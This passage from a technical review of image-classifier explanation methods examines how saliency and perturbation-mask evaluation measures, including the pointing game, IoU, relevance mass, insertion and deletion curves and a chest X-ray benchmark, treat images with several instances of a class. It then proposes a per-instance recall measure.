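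The threshold also matters, as the MultEX results showed, but the effect of the search can outweigh it. Carter and colleagues needed 9 per cent of the image to keep Inception v3 at 90 per cent confidence, while ReX needed 24 per cent to keep the label. Both set the hidden pixels to zero. The confidence requirement is stricter and should have led to larger sets, so the difference probably comes mainly from the search, although the photographs also differed. Carter and colleagues could pick pixels anywhere, whereas ReX ranks them by repeatedly dividing rectangles.

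None of these studies varied only the grid size, which should directly affect the number of regions. In a 224 by 224 pixel image, each patch of a 7 by 7 grid is 32 pixels wide. An eye and a beak in the same patch count as one piece of evidence. A finer grid could separate them, but it would also allow more of the scattered patterns that Carter and colleagues found.

Some transformers can work without filler. They process an image as a set of tokens, each representing a small patch, and *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* recommends leaving out the tokens of hidden patches. This removes artificial colours and edges, but an input of only a few tokens may still be unlike those the transformer was trained on. Jiang and colleagues used blur and grey for their transformers too. Repeating the count for DeiT-S with dropped tokens would show how much of its apparent need for many patches comes from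 the blur.

### Removing whole objects

Another way to keep the altered images realistic is to remove an object and paint in a plausible background. *OCCAM* (Russo, Giordano and colleagues, 2026) does this for ResNets, a vision transformer and vision-language models such as CLIP. A multimodal language model names objects in the photograph, a segmentation model finds the pixels for each name, and an inpainting model replaces them. OCCAM treats the resulting drop in the classifier's confidence as the object's contribution.

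The method detects redundant evidence poorly because it removes one concept at a time. If an image contains two dogs, either of which would be enough for the classifier, and the method treats them as separate concepts, neither seems to matter. If it groups both as "dog", it removes them together and the drop is large, but this doesn't show that either dog alone would have been enough.

An example in *OCCAM* has the same weakness. A language model summarises the results for a class of parrots, notes that removing the beak or the eye hardly lowers the confidence, and concludes that the classifier does not mainly use them. But the drops would also be small if the classifier could use the eye when the beak is missing, and the beak when the eye is missing. Russo and colleagues could distinguish these cases by also removing concepts in pairs. If removing both the beak and the eye lowers the confidence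 by far more than the sum of the separate drops, the two are at least partly redundant.

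## Whether evaluation methods reward or punish several regions

Removing objects one at a time and in pairs shows which of them a classifier uses, but researchers rarely evaluate masks this way. They usually compare a mask with human-drawn outlines, or alter parts of the image in order of their mask values and record the classifier's score. If an image contains two dogs, whether a mask scores higher or lower for marking both depends on the measure, and some widely used measures assume a single region.

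This is easy to check with an invented image of 100 by 100 pixels. It shows two dogs, each filling a square of 20 by 20 pixels, in opposite corners of a lawn. Mask A selects one dog and nothing else, which is 4 per cent of the image, and mask B selects both dogs and nothing else.

### Comparing a mask with outlines

In the pointing game, a map scores a hit if its highest point lies on any object of the class. In Extremal Contours, Karimzadeh and colleagues report relevance mass, which is the share of the map's importance that falls inside the annotation. They also report relevance rank, which is the share of the map's $k$ most important pixels that fall inside an annotation of $k$ pixels. Intersection over union (IoU) divides the area that the mask and the annotation share by the area they cover together. Saliency recall is the share of the annotated pixels that the mask selects.

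With an annotation that merges both dogs, the two masks score as follows.

| Measure | Mask A, one dog | Mask B, both dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Pointing game | hit | hit |
| Relevance mass | 1 | 1 |
| Relevance rank | about 0.52 | 1 |
| IoU | 0.5 | 1 |
| Saliency recall | 0.5 | 1 |

Relevance mass penalises only importance that falls outside the annotation, so a mask of a single pixel on one dog would also score 1. A method that can draw only one region can even score higher by marking one dog than by reaching both. A single region that reached both dogs and filled 40 per cent of the image would score 0.2.

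Relevance rank penalises mask A for omitting the second dog. The annotation has 800 pixels and mask A selects only 400, so the other 400 have to come from pixels tied at zero. If we draw them at random, about 17 land on the second dog. Rank and mass can therefore score the same masks differently. On COCO with ResNet-50, Extremal Contours led fixed-area masks by 0.088 on mass but only 0.016 on rank.

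*Black-Box Saliency Map Generation Using Bayesian Optimisation* (2020) defines a saliency ratio, which is much like relevance mass but uses a bounding box around "the desired object" instead of an outline. If that object is one particular dog, mask A scores 1 and mask B scores 0.5. A second region can therefore lower the score or leave it unchanged, depending on whether the annotator boxes one dog or both.

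*A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity* (2022) reports both saliency precision, which resembles relevance mass, and saliency recall. Reporting both is better than reporting mass alone, but recall over a merged outline still favours large objects. If an image contained two dogs, one filling 40 by 40 pixels and the other 10 by 10, a mask covering only the larger dog would have a recall of 0.94.

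### Tests that draw one rectangle

Two tests from 2017 enclose the whole mask in a single rectangle. The tightest rectangle covers 4 per cent of the image for mask A, but 100 per cent for mask B because the dogs are in opposite corners.

The first is Fong and Vedaldi's test of minimality. They threshold a map at several levels, draw the tightest box around everything above each threshold, blur the inside of the box and run the classifier again. They record the smallest box that suppresses the class probability by 80, 90, 95 and 99 per cent, where 100 per cent means that the probability has fallen to its value for a fully blurred image. On average, their own masks gave the smallest boxes at all four levels.

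Suppose either dog is enough for the classifier, with the same invented scores as before: 0.95 for both dogs, 0.90 for dog A alone, 0.88 for dog B alone and 0.02 for neither. Blurring mask A's box leaves dog B visible and suppresses the score by only 7.5 per cent, so mask A fails at every level. Mask B succeeds at every level, but only because its box covers the entire image. No single box can do better here, whichever method produced the map.

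If a high score requires both dogs, mask A has a clear advantage. Suppose the classifier's score is 0.90 with both dogs visible, 0.10 with only dog A, 0.08 with only dog B and 0.02 with neither. Blurring dog A then lowers the score to 0.08, which is 93 per cent of the drop from blurring both dogs. Mask A therefore passes the 80 and 90 per cent levels with a box covering 4 per cent of the image, while mask B still needs a box covering the whole image. Drawing a separate box around each region would reduce mask B's area to 8 per cent and remove most of this penalty.

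The small boxes in the 2017 results show that the masks were effective and compact, but the test cannot show that a method handles separate pieces of evidence well. A method that correctly marked two distant regions would have scored worse than one that marked a single region of the same total area.

Dabkowski and Gal proposed the other test. They crop the image to the tightest rectangle that contains the entire salient region, enlarge the crop to the classifier's input size and compute

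$$s(a,p)=\log\big(\max(a,0.05)\big)-\log(p),$$

where $a$ is the crop's share of the image and $p$ is the probability of the class when the classifier sees only the crop. Lower values are better. The floor of 0.05 keeps the score from becoming unstable for tiny crops, and it applies to mask A. The table uses natural logarithms and assumes that enlarging a crop does not change its probability.

| Evidence | Mask | $\max(a,0.05)$ | $p$ | $s$ |
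|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either dog is enough | A | 0.05 | 0.90 | −2.89 |
| Either dog is enough | B | 1 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Both dogs are needed | A | 0.05 | 0.10 | −0.69 |
| Both dogs are needed | B | 1 | 0.90 | 0.11 |

Mask A scores better in both cases. This is reasonable in the first case, because Dabkowski and Gal designed the metric to find the smallest sufficient region, and one dog is sufficient. In the second case it is a mistake, because mask A is not sufficient. Dog A alone gives "dog" a probability of only 0.10, but mask A still scores far better than the sufficient mask.

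The area term causes this. Going from mask A to mask B multiplies the area in the formula by 20, so including the second dog improves the score only if it raises the probability more than 20-fold. If both dogs together give 0.95, mask A wins as long as its own probability is above 0.0475. Mask B's crop is also the unaltered photograph, so its probability gives no information about the mask. Any two specks in opposite corners would get the same crop and score.

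Moving the dogs next to each other reduces the penalty but does not remove it. The crop around both would cover 8 per cent of the image and score about −2.47 if either dog is enough, compared with −2.89 for one dog.

*Black-Box Saliency Map Generation Using Bayesian Optimisation* raises a related objection, that the metric gives a better score to a map of a dog's face than to a map of the whole dog. This happens because the metric rewards the smallest sufficient region, and it is a flaw only for someone who wants to see all the evidence. The rectangle is a problem even for someone who wants the smallest sufficient region, because it counts the lawn between the dogs as part of the mask's area, though the mask did not select it. Dabkowski and Gal use a crop because a mask's detailed outline can fool the classifier, so using the mask itself would bring back that risk. Placing one crop per region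 on a blurred background would be a compromise.

In the published version, Dabkowski and Gal also note that the metric works best with classifiers that are largely unaffected by an object's scale and proportions. The test changes the dog's size as well as how much of the background is visible. A 20 by 20 crop enlarged to fill the frame shows the dog at five times its original size, which might make it easier or harder for a classifier to recognise.

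### Localisation and the largest component

Localisation benchmarks also turn the mask into a box, but they compare it with a box that a person drew. Dabkowski and Gal draw the tightest box around the whole thresholded map and count it as correct if its IoU with any true box exceeds 0.5. Mask A's box matches one dog's box exactly, so it is correct. Mask B also marks the second dog, which reduces its box's IoU with either dog's box to 0.04, so it is counted as an error.

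Phang et al. and Żołna et al. avoid this error by keeping only the largest connected component. Mask B then also succeeds, but has no advantage over mask A.

Keeping the largest component causes a different problem when one dog is partly hidden. Suppose a tree trunk hides the middle of a dog 40 pixels long, leaving 12 pixels of head and 14 of hindquarters visible. If the mask has a region on each visible part, a box around both regions is perfect. A box around the largest component alone covers 14 of the 40 pixels, so its IoU is 0.35 and it counts as an error. Keeping the largest component therefore works better for several separate objects, while enclosing the whole mask works better for a single object in pieces.

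The benchmarks can also influence which masks researchers produce. In *Supplementary Materials for "Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation"*, Fong and Vedaldi explain that they changed their objective for localisation so that masks would cover more of each object. They suppressed the five highest-ranked classes together, with a higher L1 weight and a lower exponent. With one of their thresholding methods, this reduced the localisation error from 46.0 to 43.2 per cent. The masks became worse explanations, though, because a mask for five classes at once does not explain any one of them.

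Dabkowski and Gal distinguish saliency from localisation, because a classifier may need only a dog's head while the true box includes the legs and tail. They still regard localisation as useful because the two overlap heavily. Their best localisation error rate was 36.7 per cent, close to the 34.3 per cent they cite for a method trained on true boxes. This is good evidence that their masks usually locate an object, but it doesn't show how the masks treat a second one.

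### The pointing game

The pointing game avoids boxes, which probably explains some of its popularity. Its results from 2017 and 2019 are now mainly of historical interest, but they are often the only figures available for comparing these masks with other methods.

Fong and Vedaldi tested their masks on about 20,000 COCO images with GoogLeNet. The highest point lay on an object of the right class 37.5 per cent of the time, compared with 41.1 per cent for Grad-CAM and 27.9 per cent for always pointing at the centre of the image. They had not expected their masks to be competitive, because a small decisive part or a misleading association need not lie on the object.

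Fong and colleagues ran the game on the full COCO validation set of 2014, with these results for their extremal perturbations.

| Method | VGG16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Centre of the image | 27.8% | 27.8% |
| Extremal perturbations | 51.5% | 56.5% |
| Grad-CAM | 54.2% | 57.3% |

The improvement from 37.5 per cent does not measure the benefit of the new masks, because the networks also changed and the 2017 test used only about half of the validation images. In the 2019 results, extremal perturbations did slightly worse than Grad-CAM on both networks.

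These figures don't measure whether a mask found every instance, because each class in an image contributes one hit or one miss, however many instances it has. More instances also make the game easier. A random point on the invented lawn has a 4 per cent chance of hitting a dog if there is one and 8 per cent if there are two. Both papers also report results for "difficult" images, but Fong and Vedaldi define these as images in which the target class covers less than a quarter of the area and at least two different classes are present, so an image with six dogs and nothing else doesn't qualify.

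A mask of zeros and ones has no single highest point, and the two papers deal with this differently. On COCO, Fong and colleagues add up four masks, covering from 1.8 to 10 per cent of the image, and smooth the total. If the three smaller masks mark one dog and only the largest includes a second, the peak lies on the first dog and the second has no effect on the result.

Fong and Vedaldi "average the localization of the maximum points" when there are several, which could mean averaging either the points' positions or their hits and misses. With averaged positions, mask B's point would fall in the middle of the lawn and count as a miss, although both of its regions are correct. With averaged hits and misses, mask B would score 1.

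### Insertion and deletion curves

Insertion and deletion curves use the classifier's own scores and need no outlines. They plot the class score as pixels are added to an emptied image or removed from the full one, in order of importance. A good map has a large area under the insertion curve and a small one under the deletion curve.

With redundant dogs, the deletion curve is nearly flat at first. Removing all of dog A lowers the score only from 0.95 to 0.88, and then removing dog B lowers it to 0.02. If the image contained only dog A on the same background, the score could fall from 0.90 to 0.02 within the first 4 per cent. The area under the curve would be about 0.04, compared with 0.07 for mask B, although each mask marks every dog in its image.

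The table gives the areas for masks A and B, assuming that the score changes linearly as a dog's pixels disappear or return and that the grass has no effect. Mask B ranks dog A ahead of dog B, and the pixels outside each mask follow in random order.

| Evidence | Deletion, mask A | Deletion, mask B | Insertion, mask A | Insertion, mask B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either dog is enough | 0.47 | 0.07 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
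| Both dogs are needed | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.48 | 0.85 |

Mask B does better in every comparison, but the difference is sometimes small. When either dog is enough, mask A scores almost as well as mask B on insertion but much worse on deletion. When both dogs are needed, insertion separates the masks but deletion barely does. Someone who reports only one of the two curves can therefore miss a serious omission, and an average over many photographs mixes the two cases.

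The flat start also makes deletion scores hard to compare between images. Suppose ten dogs each fill 4 per cent of an image and the model's score is 1 as long as any whole dog is visible. If we remove the dogs one after another, the score stays at 1 until 36 per cent of the image has gone, so the area under the deletion curve is at least 0.36 even though the ranking has no mistakes. Comparing methods on the same images is safer, unless mixing single-object and multi-object photographs in the sample obscures a difference between the two.

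These curves also evaluate a ranking, which is not quite the same as evaluating a mask. If a soft map gives one dog 0.9, the other 0.4 and the grass 0, the curves reward it for ranking both dogs above the grass, but a reader who sees only the map thresholded at 0.5 sees one dog.

In *Generating detailed saliency maps using model-agnostic methods* (Sakowicz, 2022), the evaluation measures gave different results for images with several instances. RISE hides random squares of a grid, and Sakowicz replaced the squares with irregular polygons. He expected this to help separate instances when the hidden areas are large, and relied mainly on insertion and deletion to detect the improvement. The polygons improved insertion and deletion scores modestly throughout, and more for images with several instances. Pointing game scores improved only when the hidden areas were large.

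This fits the analysis above, since a map can get better at marking a second dog without moving its highest point. It does not prove that the new maps marked more dogs, because sharper boundaries around the same dogs could also improve the curves. Sakowicz also mentions GLAS, which has a recursive version that removes the areas it has already found because one prominent instance may "monopolize" the map. The pointing game would count such a map as a complete success.

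### Tests with a known answer

A researcher can also build images so that the location of the evidence is known. One way is to arrange photographs of different classes in a grid and measure how much of the importance in one class's map falls in that class's cell. If each class appears only once, the test can't measure how a method handles several instances. Putting dogs in two cells of a four-cell grid would help, but only if the test scores each cell separately. If it adds up the importance in both cells, a map that highlights one dog could score as well as a map that highlights both, which is the same weakness that relevance mass has.

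Grids of different classes may also be easier than photographs with several instances of one class, because different classes compete for probability. In *What Pixels Are Enough?*, for example, the network gave a photograph of an ice-cream sundae a probability of 0.47 for "ice cream" and 0.44 for "chocolate sauce". If hiding the chocolate removed its 0.44 and left the other raw scores unchanged, the probability of "ice cream" would rise to about 0.84. Optimizing a preservation mask for "ice cream" therefore strongly favors leaving the chocolate out. A second dog does not compete with the first in this way, so success with the sundae does not show that a method can handle two dogs.

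Computer-generated scenes allow more control. One could place any number of dogs on a lawn, vary their size and distance, and train one network to report whether there is at least one dog and another to report whether there are at least two. But a network may not learn the rule used to label the images. The second network might respond to the total amount of fur, in which case one large dog could be enough for it to report at least two.

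The surest approach is to build the rule into the classifier. Suppose a dog is visible in each half of an image, and a fixed network scores the halves separately. We can then combine the scores in three ways, each with a known answer.

| Final score | Right preservation mask | Right deletion mask |
|---|---|---|
| Score of the left half | left dog | left dog |
| Higher of the two scores | either dog | both dogs |
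| Lower of the two scores | both dogs | either dog |

The table assumes that the two dogs score about equally and that the mask has to keep or destroy most of the final score. The image, the outlines and the underlying network are the same in all three rows, so a measure that uses only the outlines gives a mask the same result in each, even though the mask may be right in one and wrong in another. A test based on these rows would reveal errors in a search or an evaluation, but not how often ordinary classifiers behave like each row.

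### The chest X-ray benchmark

Omitting a region is more serious in medical images, because a patient can have several lesions. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2022) compared seven saliency methods with radiologists on ten kinds of finding. Two radiologists drew the reference outlines, and a separate group drew another set to measure how closely people agree. The main measures were IoU and the hit rate, which is another name for the pointing game.

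Grad-CAM with the network DenseNet121 was the best combination overall. Its IoU was on average 26.6 per cent worse than the radiologists' (95 per cent confidence interval 18.1 to 35.0), and its hit rate was 29.4 per cent worse (15.0 to 43.2). For lung lesions, its IoU was 76.2 per cent worse and its hit rate 65.9 per cent worse.

A map can have a low IoU and still count as a hit. In one example, a map for a pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) had an IoU of only 0.078 with the reference outline, but it scored a hit because its highest point lay inside the outline. Similarly, if an X-ray has three lesions of equal size and a map perfectly marks only one of them, its IoU is one third while its hit rate is 1.

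The abstract of the July 2022 preprint reports that the gap between Grad-CAM and the radiologists was largest for findings that had multiple instances, were small or had complex shapes. The journal version, *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (October 2022), mentions only small size and complex shape in its abstract. The omission is a reason not to rely heavily on the result for multiple instances, though it does not show that the result was wrong. The three properties may also occur together, as when a patient has many small nodules.

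Even if the result holds, it has at least two explanations. Grad-CAM may have missed lesions that the network used, or the network may have needed only one lesion to recognise the disease. Saporta and colleagues say it is difficult to know whether the model or the saliency method is the cause. Grad-CAM does not optimise a mask, so the result is also only indirect evidence about perturbation methods.

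They also compared ensembles of 30 networks with the best single network for each finding. The ensemble had a higher IoU for all ten findings but a higher hit rate for only six. Different networks may have highlighted different parts of a disease, so that combining them covered more of it without always moving the map's highest point. But combining networks also reduces noise, which alone could improve the overlap.

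Later evaluations have kept the same measures, the hit rate and mean IoU, neither of which counts lesions. *Beyond Diagnosis* (2025) uses the hit rate to test how well multimodal language models locate nine of the ten findings. *MedicalPatchNet*, which presents a classifier designed to be self-explainable, uses both measures on the same reference outlines.

In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, three radiologists reviewed Grad-CAM maps for 912 images and considered, among other things, whether the maps had missed any concerning regions. The maps missed lesions or highlighted them too weakly in only about three to five cases, mostly involving very small or faint nodules. The mean IoU was 0.72 and the pointing accuracy was 0.91.

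Asking about missed regions is better than relying on the highest point alone. But the count covers cases, so it does not give the share of lesions found in patients who have several. The radiologists also judged whether a region mattered clinically, not whether the network used it. If the network ignored a lesion, a map that leaves it out is correct, even though ignoring the lesion is a dangerous weakness in the network.

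### Recall for each instance the model uses

A better measure would first establish which instances the classifier uses and then ask how many of those the mask found. Let $f(S)$ be the class score when the background and the instances in $S$ are visible and all other instances are hidden. The use of instance $i$ is the largest increase in score that it can produce in any combination with the others:

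$$u_i=\max_{S\not\ni i}\,\big[f(S\cup\{i\})-f(S)\big].$$

Taking the maximum ensures that redundant instances count. Dog B adds only 0.05 when dog A is visible, but 0.86 when dog A is hidden. We can call an instance used if $u_i$ is at least some threshold $\delta$, such as 0.1.

The next step is to decide whether the mask found the instance. Requiring it to cover most of the dog would be unfair, since the classifier may need only the face. Fong and Vedaldi found that eyes were more salient than feet in all 76 animal classes they examined. It is better to show the classifier only the selected part of the instance, $m_i$, in the combination $S_i$ where the whole instance helped most:

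$$c_i=\frac{f(S_i\cup m_i)-f(S_i)}{u_i}.$$

An instance counts as found if $c_i$ is at least 0.9, which means the selected part has nearly all the effect of the whole instance. Recall is the fraction of used instances that are found.

For the invented image, the results depend on the classifier, as they should. The last row covers the case where dog B never changes the score by more than 0.01.

| How the classifier uses the dogs | Recall, mask A | Recall, mask B | Share of mask B on used dogs |
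|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Both are needed | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Only dog A matters | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

The last column is necessary because a mask of the whole image would have perfect recall. However, including area outside the used instances is not always an error, since the model may also be using nearby evidence, such as a spoon beside the chocolate sauce. Evaluators should hide such an area and check whether the score changes before counting it against a mask.

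A recall of 0.5 can be correct. If two dogs are redundant evidence, meaning either is enough for the prediction, a preservation mask should find one of them and a deletion mask should find both. If they are joint evidence, meaning both are needed, a preservation mask should find both and a deletion mask should find one. Evaluations should therefore report results separately for redundant and joint evidence, and compare them with what the method was designed to find. For a list of alternative explanations, an evaluation would compute recall for all the entries together and then check that each entry is sufficient by itself.

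To find which of $n$ instances the classifier uses, the measure has to run it $2^n$ times, or 4 times for two dogs and 1,024 times for ten. For larger groups, one could test a random sample of combinations, but this might miss an instance that matters only in a rare combination. The results will also depend on how the instances are hidden, so repeating the test with blur and with a painted-in background would be sensible.

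COCO already outlines each object separately, so researchers could apply the measure without new annotations. They would need to select photographs with at least two instances of the target class and keep the outlines separate rather than merge them as Karimzadeh and colleagues did.
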